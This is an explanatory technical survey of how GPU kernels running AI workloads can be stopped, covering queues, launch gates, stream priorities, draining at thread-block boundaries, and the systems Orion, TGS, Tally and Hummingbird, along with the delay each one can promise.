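# Preemption and interruption guarantees for GPU kernels running AI workloads

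## What happens on a GPU when an AI workload runs, and what would stopping it mean?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip with thousands of small arithmetic cores, and most large AI models do their computing on one or more GPUs. A program on the computer's central processor (the host) sends the GPU a long series of small programs called kernels, each of which does one piece of the arithmetic, such as a matrix multiplication. Preemption means taking a processor away from running work before it finishes. Operating systems have preempted programs on central processors for decades. Preemption is harder on a GPU, partly because so many computations are in progress at once and partly because the operating system is not involved in most of the communication between the program and the GPU.

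Cloud operators want preemption so they can run a training job on a GPU that is also used to serve users' requests, and interrupt the job when a request arrives. Engineers of self-driving cars want it because a vision model's output may be useless if it is late. Anyone who wants to pause or shut off an AI model also has to deal with the running kernel and the work queued behind it. A cloud operator may accept a delay that is short enough nearly every time, while a safety engineer wants a limit on the delay that always holds. Most of the research deals with NVIDIA's GPUs and uses NVIDIA's terms.

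### One step of a language model

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token requires a pass through the model called a decode step. *Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that ran 1,429 kernels per decode step, and 1,278 after its engineers removed some auxiliary ones. Gilman and Walls (2021), in *Characterizing Concurrency Mechanisms for NVIDIA GPUs under Deep Learning Workloads*, found that image and speech models also run many kernels one after another, both in training and in use.

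A kernel consists of many threads that run the same instructions on different data. *Hardware Compute Partitioning on NVIDIA GPUs for Composable Systems* (Bakita and Anderson) gives the example of adding two arrays. An ordinary program would loop over the entries, while the kernel has one thread for each entry. Threads are grouped into thread blocks, and the GPU places all of a block's threads on one streaming multiprocessor (SM), a processor with its own registers and small shared memory. NVIDIA's AD102 chip has 144 SMs with 128 cores each, or 18,432 cores in total.

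Unless something interrupts it, a block stays on its SM until all its threads have finished. In the model that Tanasic, Gelado and colleagues describe in *Enabling Preemptive Multiprogramming on GPUs*, the hardware then gives that SM the next block of the same kernel. Many kernels have more blocks than the GPU can hold at once. Gilman and Walls found that these made up 71% of the kernels in training the image model VGG-19, 60% when the language model BERT was answering requests, and under 3% for the image model ResNet-34. Halfway through such a kernel, some blocks have finished and left their results in the GPU's main memory, some have not started, and some are on the SMs with their intermediate values in registers and shared memory. If someone stops the kernel at that moment, only the blocks on the SMs can lose work.

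### From the host program to the SMs

The framework that runs the model, such as PyTorch, launches kernels through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming interface. Each launch goes into a stream, a queue whose entries run in order. The steps below this level were long obscure because the part of NVIDIA's driver that performs them is closed source. Yan, Karlin and Grant recovered them in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (2026). They set a hardware watchpoint on the last address the driver writes to, which froze the program at each write and let them read the commands the driver had just prepared.

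The driver writes the commands into a buffer in memory. It then puts a pointer to them in a circular queue, advances an index, and writes the queue's number to a GPU register called the doorbell. After that, the GPU fetches the commands without further help from the host. The operating system sets up the memory mappings in advance and takes no part in individual launches.

A few names are needed for the rest:

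- A *context* is the GPU state belonging to one process, including its memory mappings and its queues of work.
- A *channel* is one of those ring-shaped queues together with its bookkeeping. The driver maps streams onto channels.
- A *time-slice group* is a set of channels that the GPU schedules as a unit. Ordinarily a process's compute channels form one group.
- A *runlist* is the list of groups that take turns on a given part of the GPU.

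*VUDA* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a GPU schedules groups of channels. The driver records the groups and their channels in the runlist, and the hardware scheduler cycles through it. During a group's turn, the GPU fetches pending commands from all the group's channels, and a distributor places the thread blocks on SMs. The turn ends when the group's channels are empty or when its time slice runs out, in which case the scheduler interrupts whatever the group has running.

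A GPU can have more than one runlist. Bakita and Anderson's *Demystifying NVIDIA GPU Internals to Enable Reliable GPU Management* lists 17 on an RTX 6000 Ada. The SMs share one with two copy engines (units that move data in and out of GPU memory), while the other copy engines and the video units have their own.

The GPU still has work to run after the host program stops launching kernels, because the host submits each kernel without waiting for the previous one to finish. *Fearless Concurrency on the GPU* (2026) imitated the decode steps of two Qwen3 language models with chains of calibrated kernels, and within a step the host submitted launches faster than the GPU could execute them. In *Berth*, which presents a system for sharing GPUs between services and training jobs, Khodabandehlou, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026) say that a training framework also has work queued almost all the time.

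A CUDA graph records a sequence of kernels once, and the host can then replay all of it with a single launch. According to *CoRun* (2026), serving software commonly uses graphs for decode steps, whose shape hardly changes, but launches kernels one at a time when the model reads in a prompt, because prompts vary too much in length. One graph launch can queue a thousand or more kernels on the GPU. If the host program freezes a moment later, the GPU still has the rest of the step to run.

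The queue is not always full, though. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) looked at a model serving a single request on an H100, a fast data-centre GPU, without graphs. Launching a kernel took about three times as long as running it, so the GPU sat idle between kernels. On the slower L4, launching the same kernels took a small fraction of their running time. The amount of work in the queue when a workload is stopped therefore depends on the GPU, how many requests the model serves together, and whether the software uses graphs.

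### Processes that share a GPU

Several processes often share a GPU. NVIDIA offers three ways for them to do so, which differ in what a stop can affect.

By default, processes that share a GPU use time-slicing. Each process has its own context and its own time-slice group, and only one of them has kernels on the SMs at any moment. The GPU already interrupts running kernels whenever a slice expires and another process is waiting. Gilman and Walls reported in 2021 that users could set neither priorities nor slice length. Slice length is now adjustable, as Khodabandehlou and colleagues describe four GPU-wide presets and a call, requiring no special privileges, through which the driver sets each context's slice. There is still no way to set priorities, and an interrupted process gets the GPU back at its next turn. Time-slicing alone therefore suspends a process only briefly each time, so anyone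 who wants a lasting stop has to keep the process from getting another turn.

The Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets kernels from several processes run at the same time. NVIDIA's *Multi-Process Service* describes a server process that owns the scheduling resources and serves as its clients' shared connection to the GPU. Bakita and Anderson examined the runlist of a GPU with three tasks, two of them MPS clients, and found two groups where there had been three. One group was for the independent task, and the other was for the server and contained both clients' channels. The clients keep separate memory mappings but share a single turn on the GPU, so the GPU cannot end one client's turn without ending the other's.

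A fatal fault in one MPS client, such as a kernel that reads outside its memory, can crash the others, which Bakita and Anderson confirmed on recent hardware. MPS has client priorities, but NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* calls them only a performance hint to the driver.

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), available on some data-centre GPUs, divides the chip into up to seven instances. NVIDIA says each instance has its own SMs and its own path through the memory system, and promises that one client cannot affect the work or scheduling of another. This removes much of the need to stop other tenants' work when a tenant only wants its own share of the GPU on time. However, MIG does not itself stop a process. A process inside an instance still has its queue and its running kernel, so an operator who wants to halt it faces the same problem as on an undivided GPU.

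### What counts as stopped

Stopping a GPU workload can mean that no new kernels start, that the running kernel leaves the SMs, or that the process's memory becomes free. A system can do one of these without the others.

A launch gate is software that keeps new kernels from starting by deciding whether a process may send them to the GPU. In Berth, by Khodabandehlou and colleagues, a small library loaded into each process holds back the training job's launches while a user's request is in progress. A gate on the host cannot recall kernels already in the GPU's queue, so Berth also limits how much the training job may queue.

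Software can also block a task's work on the GPU's side by disabling the task's channels, which the scheduler then skips. When Bakita and Anderson disabled all of a task's channels, neither kernel launches nor copies could complete until they enabled the channels again. Every channel must be disabled. They criticise an earlier method that stopped a task by leaving it out of the compute runlist, because on a chip with a second runlist for copies, the task's copies can continue and slow down whatever runs next.

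None of this removes the kernel already running on the SMs. That may not matter much for short kernels, but Tanasic and colleagues point to programs built around a persistent kernel, which occupies the GPU and keeps waiting for the host to send it data. Such a program needs no further launches, so a launch gate would not end it.

There are four ways to clear the SMs. The first is to let the kernel finish (non-preemptive completion). The second is to start no new thread blocks and wait for the running ones to finish (draining). The third is to interrupt the blocks partway and save their registers and shared memory so that they can resume (full preemption). The fourth is to end the blocks without saving anything. When GPUs ran every kernel to completion, Tanasic and colleagues proposed adding draining and full preemption to the hardware. Today's time-slicer routinely interrupts kernels partway,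 but only to switch between groups.

When a process loses its turn on the GPU, its model's weights normally stay in GPU memory, ready for its next turn. An operator who needs room for another large model gains little from idle SMs while that memory is full. Someone who wants a model to stop running might accept full memory for a while, but the model can start again quickly as long as its weights and queue are intact.

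A pause has to keep everything the work needs in order to continue: the weights, the results so far, the queue, and the state of any block interrupted partway. A kill ends the work without saving its state and may also free the memory. Killing is often simpler when a process has the GPU to itself, but an ordinary kill is dangerous under MPS, where processes share the GPU. NVIDIA warns that if someone ends a client by signal while it has work outstanding, the server and the other clients may hang or produce corrupted results, and all of them then need a restart. The safe method is to first use a command that has the server destroy the client's GPU contexts. This ends the client's GPU work, but its host process receives an error and keeps running, and the operator can then kill it separately.

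### The delay, and what would count as a guarantee

The *blocking delay* is the time from the request to stop or yield until the running work has left the GPU's processors. Freeing the memory comes afterwards and does not count towards it. If nobody can interrupt the running kernel or withhold the queue behind it, the delay is

D = r + q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ

where r is the time the running kernel still needs and the q's are the running times of the n kernels queued behind it. A gate on the GPU's side removes the q's. Draining and full preemption shorten r, at a price.

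Claims about D vary in strength, and sometimes D has no bound. If a kernel is persistent or stuck in an endless loop, r has no limit, so a system that waits for kernels to finish may wait forever.

More often, someone has measured the delay. Khodabandehlou and colleagues launched a tiny kernel at random moments while another process kept the GPU busy, between 198 and 351 times for each setting, and reported the median, 99th percentile and longest delays. These figures are useful, but the longest observed delay is not an upper limit. After 300 independent trials, one can be 95% confident only that no more than about 1% of future delays will exceed the longest one seen, provided the workload, driver and GPU stay the same. That may be enough for an operator with a latency target, but a service that stops work a million times a day could still see thousands of longer delays.

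The strongest grade of guarantee is a worst-case bound, a delay that cannot be exceeded as long as stated assumptions hold. Researchers in real-time scheduling prove such bounds by response-time analysis, usually for how long a task takes to finish. But Bakita and Anderson examined three published approaches and found that each relied on a false assumption about the hardware.

One of the three assumed that the GPU starts kernels in the order the host launched them, so that a job never waits for jobs released after it. But a process has only eight compute channels by default. If ten jobs each use their own stream, the ninth and tenth must wait for a channel, and in Bakita and Anderson's experiments the tenth could get one first. The ninth job is then delayed by a later job, which the proof had ruled out. The mathematics was correct, and a system that used no more streams than channels would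 have avoided this particular failure.

NVIDIA publishes little about its scheduling hardware, so the corrected rules come from driver source code, patents and experiments on nine GPUs released between 2016 and 2022. Bakita and Anderson show that a safe analysis needs these rules, but they do not claim that the rules are enough.

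## How long is the wait if the running kernel is left to finish?

Letting the running kernel finish needs no special hardware and loses no work. According to *GPREEMPT* (Fan, Ren and colleagues), this approach works for a broad range of programs but can be slow. The wait, or blocking delay D, consists of the time r that the running kernel still needs and the running times of the kernels queued behind it.

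Suppose a 60 ms kernel has just started and twenty kernels of 3 ms each are in the queue. Then

D = 60 + 20 × 3 = 120 ms.

If the request to stop comes at a random moment during the 60 ms kernel, the time left in that kernel, r, averages 30 ms. The twenty 3 ms kernels queued behind it add 60 ms, so the total wait, D, averages 90 ms. Closing a launch gate when the request arrives would leave all twenty in the queue, so the gate has to limit the queue in advance. If it never allows more than two of them to wait, D is at most 66 ms. If it submits each kernel only after the previous one has ended, D is at most 60 ms, and no gate on the host can lower that limit.

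Counting kernels is a crude way to limit the queue, since two waiting kernels might also take 60 ms each, which would bring D to 180 ms. A limit on total running time is safer, but the gate then needs each kernel's running time in advance. A short queue also wastes time, because the GPU sits idle while the host detects that a kernel has ended and sends another. If that takes 10 µs, the GPU is idle about 0.3% of the time with 3 ms kernels and two thirds of the time with 5 µs kernels.

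### How long AI kernels run

A 60 ms kernel is unusually long. *Orion* (Strati, Ma and Klimovic, 2024) reports profiles of image and language models on a V100, an older data-centre GPU. Kernels typically ran for tens to hundreds of microseconds in inference (using a trained model) and for hundreds to thousands of microseconds in training. Newer measurements of large language models reach somewhat higher. *Hummingbird* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports kernel times of 5 µs to 7.49 ms for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an A100, and up to tens of milliseconds across the models studied.

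The typical kernel is a poor guide to the typical wait, though. Long kernels take up more of the GPU's time, so a request to stop is more likely to arrive during one of them. If the GPU is always busy, the request comes at a random moment and L is the length of a kernel, then the average remaining time is

mean r = E[L²] / (2 E[L]),

where E means the average over all kernels. Take a workload with 99 kernels of 0.1 ms and one of 10 ms. The average kernel lasts 0.2 ms, but half of all requests to stop arrive during the 10 ms kernel, and the mean of r is 2.5 ms.

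Gilman and Walls found that kernels longer than 1 ms took up 57% of the running time when training the image model ResNet-50 on an RTX 3090, 42% for VGG-19 and 10% for a speech model. For three other image models, including the larger ResNet-152, the share was between 3% and 7%. They trained ResNet-152 on batches of 64 images and ResNet-50 on batches of 128, so the amount of data per kernel may matter more than the size of the model. In inference, kernels this long were negligible.

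The queue can add more to the wait than the running kernel does. In the *Orion* experiments, five models, each training alone on the V100, completed 4.9 to 12.5 iterations per second, so one iteration took 80 to 204 ms. A scheduler that switches jobs only between iterations can make a newly arrived request wait that long, even if no single kernel lasts more than a few milliseconds.

CUDA graphs and other compiled sequences of kernels have a similar effect. *Strait* (Zhao and Georgantas, 2026) reports that such a sequence runs from start to finish without interruption, so once a gate on the host lets one through, the wait lasts until all its remaining kernels finish.

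### Stream priorities

CUDA lets a program give its streams different priorities. Work in a high-priority stream goes ahead of waiting work in lower-priority streams, but it does not interrupt work that is already running.

Strati, Graham and colleagues (2026) observed in *Mosaic* that when two streams have equal priority, the GPU places all the thread blocks of the first kernel before any block of the second. For example, if the first kernel has enough blocks to fill the GPU ten times and each round of blocks takes 0.3 ms, a second kernel that arrives at the start waits about 3 ms, because even the tenth round fills the GPU until it ends. If the second kernel has higher priority, its blocks take the next free places and it waits at most about 0.3 ms. Gilman and Walls found that blocks already running always stay where they are.

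Stream priorities help the urgent kernel, but they don't stop the low-priority one, whose remaining blocks start as soon as there is room for them. If nobody launches high-priority work, the priorities have no effect. They also apply only among streams in the same context, so Gilman and Walls had to put both jobs into one process to test them.

Stream priorities have limited benefit even for urgent work, because a model runs many kernels in sequence. Whenever one inference kernel ends, blocks from the training job can start running before the next inference kernel arrives, which then has to wait for them to finish. Gilman and Walls call this compounded delay. If a thousand kernels each wait 0.1 ms, the request finishes 100 ms late. Ng, Demoulin and Liu (2023), who built the serving system Paella, also found that stream priorities are prone to head-of-line blocking, where work at the front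 of a queue holds up more urgent work behind it.

Zhao and Georgantas measured the effect on an L4 GPU by running ResNet-50 at high priority next to RoBERTa, a low-priority language model that used many registers and much shared memory. In one case that they examined closely, ResNet-50's kernels took more than 3.4 times as long in total as when it ran alone, despite its priority, and the gaps between them grew more than 6.6-fold. Next to a lighter image model, the kernels took 1.7 times as long.

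### Orion's launch gate

Orion is a library that adds a launch gate to stream priorities. It intercepts the kernels and memory operations of several jobs and puts them into separate software queues. One job has high priority, and the others are "best-effort", meaning they may use whatever capacity is left.

Orion submits high-priority kernels immediately. It submits a best-effort kernel if no high-priority request is in progress, or if the kernel needs few enough SMs and makes different demands on the GPU from the high-priority kernel (for example, one is limited by arithmetic and the other by memory). It also adds up the expected durations of the best-effort kernels it has submitted. Once the total exceeds 2.5% of the time a high-priority request takes on its own, Orion submits no more best-effort kernels until the GPU has finished those already submitted.

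For a 20 ms request this cap is 0.5 ms. However, Orion checks the total before it adds the next kernel, so a 60 ms kernel can pass the check when little else is outstanding. If T is the cap and L is the longest best-effort kernel, then the expected work on the GPU can reach

T + L = 0.5 + 60 = 60.5 ms.

If every kernel took 3 ms, the wait would be 3.5 ms. The cap limits the delay from queued kernels, so the remaining wait is mostly the running time of one kernel.

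T + L is not a worst-case bound, because the expected durations come from profiling each job beforehand. Kernels run more slowly when they share the GPU, as ResNet-50 did on the L4, and their duration can also change with the input. Some work can also bypass the gate. Orion submits memory copies directly, without applying the cap, and it intercepts the launch functions that its test workloads needed, so a program that launches kernels through another function could avoid it. *Efficient Performance-Aware GPU Sharing with Compatibility and Isolation through Kernel Space Interception* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues) criticises existing sharing systems for supporting only CUDA programs and isolating them weakly, and moves the interception into the operating system. That move seems necessary if the gate is to hold back a program that doesn't cooperate.

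Strati, Ma and Klimovic tested Orion on the V100 with five models. They paired each model, answering high-priority requests, with each of the five training in the background. They timed the requests using either a recording from a self-driving system or a random arrival process, and repeated each experiment three times. On average, Orion kept the 99th-percentile latency, the time within which 99% of requests finish, within 14% of its value on a dedicated GPU. With REEF-N, a scheduler that lets urgent kernels overtake others before submission but takes less account of interference, that latency was 2.5 to 3.4 times the dedicated value.

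As a result, the training jobs ran 25% to 37% slower with random arrivals than they would have on a GPU of their own, although one GPU was now doing the work of two. Raising the cap recovers some of that speed. When the high-priority model was ResNet-101, raising it from 10% to 20% of request latency increased training speed by 12% but also increased request latency by 30%, from 23 to 30 ms.

Orion did worse in later tests by Hu and colleagues. They ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an A100 with a recorded pattern of chat requests, while a second language model summarised conversations in the background. The share of requests that met their latency target was 8.1 times lower under Orion than when Llama had the GPU to itself. They blame competition for memory bandwidth, which Orion's simple division of kernels into arithmetic-heavy and memory-heavy does not prevent.

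This result comes from a rival system, but *Mosaic*, which shares two authors with *Orion*, reports a similar problem. With ResNet-50 as the high-priority job, 99th-percentile latency reached 3.4 times its undisturbed value in tests of Orion and of a scheduler that gives each job its own SMs. Orion's 14% figure therefore describes its performance with particular models and is not a reliable guide to others.

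Mosaic's scheduler predicts how much each best-effort kernel would slow the high-priority job, and admits the kernel only if the job should still meet its latency target. In the workloads tested, 99th-percentile latency stayed below or very close to the target. *Strait* makes its predictions for whole batches of requests instead, and lowered the deadline miss rate for high-priority requests by 1 to 11 percentage points. Both systems make harmful overlap rarer, but neither can stop a kernel that is already running if the prediction was wrong. A 99th-percentile target also sets no limit on the latency of the slowest 1% of requests.

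### Rate control in TGS

*Transparent GPU Sharing in Container Clouds for Deep Learning Workloads* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents TGS, a system that limits how fast a job may launch kernels. TGS is meant for a production training job that shares a GPU with an opportunistic one, each in its own container (an isolated package of software).

Kernels sent earlier may still be running on the GPU when the queue is empty, so Wu and colleagues reject the simpler design of releasing opportunistic kernels whenever the production job has none waiting. Instead, they detect contention by monitoring the production job's launch rate. A training job can launch its next kernels only as fast as the earlier ones deliver their results, so any contention slows its launches.

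Let R be the production job's launch rate when it runs alone, β the rate that TGS allows the opportunistic job, and α(β) the production job's resulting rate. TGS looks for the largest β for which

α(β) ≥ R.

In practice, TGS counts thread blocks rather than kernels, because kernels vary so much in size. It also tolerates small drops in α. It first raises β rapidly, then in small steps while α stays close to R, and cuts β by a constant factor when α falls. If α falls far enough, TGS sets β to zero and starts again. Internet congestion control works in much the same way.

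Wu and colleagues tried this on an A100. When ResNet-50 was the production job and another image model trained beside it without any control, ResNet-50 lost 43% of its normal speed. With TGS it lost 10.8%. With two small models that hardly competed, the loss was 5%. In a stream of 100 jobs with running times taken from a Microsoft cluster, production jobs took 6% longer on average than with exclusive use of the GPU. The opportunistic jobs took 48% as long as they would have if they had waited their turn.

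These are good results for training jobs that last hours, but they have little to do with how long a single stop takes. Setting β to zero stops new kernels from being submitted, but those already submitted still have to finish. Limiting the average rate also doesn't directly limit how much work is outstanding at any moment. TGS reacts only after the production job has slowed down, which may be too late for a request that should take a few milliseconds. *Tally* (2024) reports that systems like TGS raised the 99th-percentile latency of inference by 188.9%. Tally schedules at the level of thread blocks and raised that latency by 7.2% on average, while achieving more than 80% of TGS's throughput.

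### Kernels that run for a long time or never end

Some recent inference engines fuse all the kernels of a decode step into one to avoid the overhead of launching them separately. The fused kernel lasts about as long as the whole step. In a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token), the GPU has to read every weight from memory at each step, which sets a rough minimum on the kernel's duration. Eight billion weights of two bytes each take up 16 GB, and an H100 reads about 3.35 TB per second, so the fused kernel needs at least 4.8 ms. For 70 billion weights of one byte each, the minimum is about 21 ms. Long conversations increase the time because the GPU also has to read the stored context.

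Fusing a decode step's kernels into one doesn't make the wait longer if the whole step would have been in the GPU's queue anyway, but it does remove places to stop. When a step consists of a thousand or more kernels, a gate on the GPU's side could hold back the work at any boundary between them. With a single kernel, the first boundary would come at the end of the step. If that kernel also looped over the tokens of an answer, the first boundary would come at the end of the answer, which would take almost five seconds for 1,000 tokens at 4.8 ms each.

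A persistent kernel doesn't finish on its own, but its programmers can make it check a flag in memory after each piece of work and exit once the host has set the flag. The wait is then at most the time needed to finish the longest piece of work, read the flag and exit. Operators can rely on this bound if they wrote or inspected the kernel, but otherwise they have to trust that it checks the flag.

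A kernel stuck in an endless loop may never reach the check. No software can decide for every program whether it will end, so a gate can't screen out all such kernels in advance. Profiling can't either, since a kernel may end on the profiled input and loop forever on another. Under Orion's rules, the unfinished kernel would eventually prevent further best-effort launches, because the total would pass the cap and the GPU would never report the work as complete. But the stuck kernel would stay on the SMs, and if it filled all of them, high-priority kernels sent to the same GPU would wait forever.

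## How long does it take to drain a kernel at thread-block boundaries?

Draining stops a kernel between thread blocks. The GPU starts no new blocks and lets those already on the SMs finish, so the SMs become free one after another. The kernel loses no work, and to resume it later, a scheduler only has to track which blocks remain.

The blocking delay is the longest time that any running block still needs. If m blocks are running and need a further b₁, b₂, …, bₘ, then

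D = max(b₁, b₂, …, bₘ).

On a GPU with 100 SMs that each hold one block at a time, a kernel with 10,000 blocks of 0.3 ms each runs in 100 rounds, or 30 ms in total. If the request to stop arrives just after the kernel starts, waiting for the whole kernel to finish takes 30 ms, while draining the running blocks takes 0.3 ms.

Draining takes longer and wastes more capacity when blocks vary in length. Suppose 100 SMs each run one block, and 99 of the blocks have 0.05 ms left while one has 5 ms left. The drain takes 5 ms, and 99 SMs are idle for nearly all of it. A scheduler could give those SMs to an urgent kernel immediately, but anyone who needs the old kernel off the GPU has to wait for the last block. Even blocks of equal length waste some capacity if they started at different times. If their starts are evenly spread, the average SM is idle for about half of the drain.

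### How long blocks last

Hu and colleagues timed thread blocks on an A100 during training and inference for image, language and image-language models. They found that 99.999% of the blocks finished within 400 µs, though whole kernels could run far longer. Programmers keep blocks small so that many can run in parallel. A longer prompt usually adds blocks or kernels, while each block takes about as long as before, so the time to drain a kernel should be easier to predict than the time to finish it.

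A drain has to wait for every running block, so long blocks can delay it even if they are only one in 100,000. If the GPU is running 400 blocks and the long ones are scattered at random, about one drain in 250 will include a long one. The true share would be higher, because long blocks spend more time on the SMs. Nothing limits how long these blocks run, and Hu and colleagues say their duration depends on the programmer.

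*Tally* estimates the benefit of draining at block boundaries for one pair of jobs on an A100. While the speech model Whisper was training, a scheduler that waited for kernels to finish would have needed about 10 ms to free the GPU. Waiting only for blocks to finish would have taken about 304 µs. The GPU was needed for a request to a small BERT model, which took 3.93 ms on its own, so the request could tolerate the shorter delay but not the longer one.

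Short drains can still add up. *ExpertPlex* (2026) reports timings for the grouped matrix multiplications in MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. They took 17.7 to 34.7 µs when the model was generating tokens and 1.8 to 2.9 ms when it was processing a 16,000-token prompt. Every layer runs such an operation, so in a 60-layer model, a wait of 2 ms per layer would delay another user's token by 120 ms. Drains of 0.3 ms would still delay it by 18 ms.

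### Splitting a kernel into smaller launches

*Preemptive Thread Block Scheduling with Online Structural Runtime Prediction* (2014) proposed new rules for the hardware that hands out thread blocks, such as running the kernel with the shortest remaining time first. Timing a kernel's first few blocks would be enough to predict when the kernel will finish, since its running time is roughly a linear function of block time. But users can't change the rules on NVIDIA's GPUs, so software has to drain kernels indirectly, by leaving the GPU with no more blocks to start.

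A scheduler can stop a kernel at a thread-block boundary by splitting it into slices, launching them one at a time, and not launching the next slice. *Kernelet* (2013), an early system that split kernels this way, put a run of consecutive blocks in each slice. It ran slices of different kernels together to get more work out of a GPU.

Splitting a kernel is complicated because each block uses its number to find its data. If a kernel has 16 blocks and the scheduler launches four slices of four, the GPU numbers the blocks in every slice from 0 to 3, so all four slices would do the work of the first. Tally and Hummingbird (Hu et al.) add an offset parameter to each kernel and rewrite its code to add the offset to the block number. The third slice gets an offset of 8, so its blocks do the work of blocks 8 to 11.

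Slices that are too small leave SMs empty, while large ones take several rounds. Hummingbird starts from the number of blocks that just fills the GPU,

N = S × o × T / t,

where S is the number of SMs, T the number of threads an SM can hold, t the number of threads per block, and o the fraction of the SM's thread capacity that the kernel can use, given its demand for registers and shared memory. For an A100 with 108 SMs and 2,048 threads per SM, a kernel with 256 threads per block and o = 0.5 gives

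N = 108 × 0.5 × 2,048 / 256 = 432 blocks.

A kernel of 4,096 blocks would need ten slices. If memory bandwidth limits the kernel, Hummingbird reduces the number of blocks per slice further, until smaller slices no longer run faster.

The delay is at most the time of one slice, provided that no other slice is waiting in the GPU's queue. Keeping the queue that short leaves the GPU idle between slices. Hu and colleagues put the time to check that a slice has finished at about 5 µs, and the time to launch the next at 6 to 7 µs. Their average slice takes 77 µs, so the GPU would be idle for about 13% of the time. Each slice also ends with a small drain, in which SMs that finish early wait for the last block, even if nobody has asked for a stop.

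When Hu and colleagues ran a Mistral model in the background while a Llama model served requests, splitting kernels alone reduced the background job's throughput by 37%. Hummingbird cut this loss to 1.3% with two changes. It predicts when a slice will end and launches the next one just in time, which avoids most of the checks. It also merges slices back into whole kernels when the urgent job has been idle for a while.

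Hummingbird's average delay on the A100 was between 121 and 165 µs, depending on the workload. With splitting, the 99th-percentile time per token for the Llama model was 10.9 ms, compared with 10.6 ms when it ran alone on the GPU. Hu and colleagues turned off the GPU's automatic clock-speed changes to reduce variation, so delays on an ordinary server may vary more.

Hummingbird also claims that splitting kernels caps the delay at 400 µs. This cap can't hold while the system is running kernels whole, because a request that arrives unexpectedly has to wait for the full kernel to finish. Some kernels in the paper's GPT-2 training job last tens of milliseconds. Hummingbird reports that these waits hardly affect the average delay, because most interruptions come during short gaps between requests, when kernels are split. The system also tries to predict the next request so that a whole kernel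 fits into the gap. However, an operator's order to stop the job won't follow the pattern of users' requests, and it may well come during a quiet period, when kernels run whole.

### A flag that blocks check before taking more work

FLEP and EffiSha, two systems from 2017, used a compiler to rewrite kernels so that they could yield the GPU before finishing. FLEP could take back all or only some of the SMs. *Tally* notes that EffiSha, which also schedules at the block level, needs the application's source code.

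Tally can split kernels, but it can also rewrite them to check a flag. In place of the original 16 blocks, for example, it launches two "worker" blocks. Each worker repeatedly

1. checks whether the scheduler has set the flag, and exits if it has;
2. takes the next number from a counter in GPU memory;
3. does the work of the original block with that number.

When the workers exit, the counter records how far the kernel has got. Tally can later relaunch the workers to continue from there.

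The rewriting can cause a deadlock when threads in a block wait for one another at barriers. A thread that finishes early goes to a new barrier at the end of the loop, while the rest may be waiting for it at one of the original barriers, so neither group can continue. Tally avoids this by sending all threads to a single barrier, where the code checks whether they have all finished and, if not, sends the unfinished ones back to where they were.

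These changes slowed 10,000 kernels from background jobs by an average of 25%, compared with 1% for intercepting the programs' calls to the GPU. Tally does not modify high-priority kernels. The benefit was clearest for BERT requests served beside six different training jobs. When Tally gave BERT priority but did not rewrite the training kernels, 99th-percentile latency rose as much as tenfold. With rewritten kernels, it rose by 4.0% on average and 6.2% at most.

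Tally tries several numbers of slices and workers for each background kernel, then picks the fastest version whose estimated delay is below a limit, by default 0.0316 ms. For a kernel with a flag, the estimate is

estimated delay = kernel time × workers / blocks.

In the earlier example, 100 workers would process 10,000 blocks in 30 ms, so the estimated drain time is 0.3 ms, which is correct because the blocks are equal. Now suppose 9,900 blocks take 0.1 ms each and the other 100 take 5 ms each. If the workers share the load evenly, the kernel takes 14.9 ms and the estimate is 0.149 ms, the average length of a block. But if the drain begins soon after a long block starts, it takes about 5 ms, because it lasts until the last running block finishes.

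A flag is usually the better choice when launch overhead is high, since the kernel needs only one launch unless it is interrupted. Splitting the kernel into slices is safer if the scheduler might freeze. If it does freeze, the kernel stops after the current slice because nothing launches the next one, whereas workers that check a flag continue until they run out of blocks.

### What the operator has to supply

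Tally and Hummingbird don't need source code, because they work on PTX, an intermediate code that NVIDIA's tools translate into machine code. They capture the PTX when a program loads its kernels, rewrite it and recompile it. Neither needs a patched driver to schedule kernels, although Khodabandehlou and colleagues report that Hummingbird's optional memory-offloading module needs one.

However, NVIDIA's closed libraries cuBLAS and cuDNN, which supply many of the matrix multiplications and other heavy operations in AI models, come without usable PTX. Both systems replace these libraries' kernels with kernels from CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open-source library. Hu and colleagues could replace most of the closed kernels, and say that CUTLASS is equally fast.

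When Khodabandehlou and colleagues tested Tally's released code, it met the latency targets for 24.5% of requests on average, against 97.9% for the same services running alone. They explain that Tally comes with its own build of PyTorch, which lacks cuDNN, and that most services were too slow with this build even when nothing else was running. The result therefore reflects the change of software more than any slowness in draining.

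*LithOS* (Coppock, 2025) presents an operating system for GPUs that does not need PTX. Its "atomizer" can also split kernels from closed libraries. Hu and colleagues say that this method has considerably more overhead than their own because it creates many threads that exit as soon as they start.

It is hard to tell how quickly LithOS itself drains a kernel. Its code wasn't public, so Hu and colleagues rebuilt its main parts, and their version could split only open-source kernels. Hummingbird met latency targets 5.6 times as often as this version, but Hu and colleagues attribute part of the gap to competition for memory between jobs running side by side, which has little to do with draining. Khodabandehlou and colleagues also built a version, but it left out the atomizer, which splits kernels.

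Hu and colleagues propose intercepting the creation of each CUDA graph and splitting it into smaller graphs that each last at most 400 µs.

### Blocks that wait for one another

Splitting and flags both depend on a block being able to finish without waiting for blocks that haven't started. CUDA's ordinary rules require this, and *Kernelet* found it to be true of most kernels in NVIDIA's sample code and a common set of benchmarks. But some algorithms use a kernel-wide barrier, where every block waits until all the others arrive.

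Sorensen, Evrard and Donaldson (2017), in *Cooperative Kernels*, showed that a kernel with a barrier that every block must reach ran correctly on a GTX Titan X with 56 blocks but hung with 57. The GPU had room for only 56 blocks, which stayed on their SMs waiting for the 57th, and the 57th couldn't start until one of them left.

Splitting causes the same deadlock in a kernel that would otherwise run correctly. The blocks in the first slice wait at the barrier for those in the second, but the scheduler launches the second slice only after the first has finished. With two workers and 16 blocks, both workers also get stuck at the barrier, and neither returns to check the flag.

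If all the blocks are already on the SMs, a drain doesn't cause a deadlock, but it takes as long as letting the kernel finish because every block has to pass all the remaining barriers.

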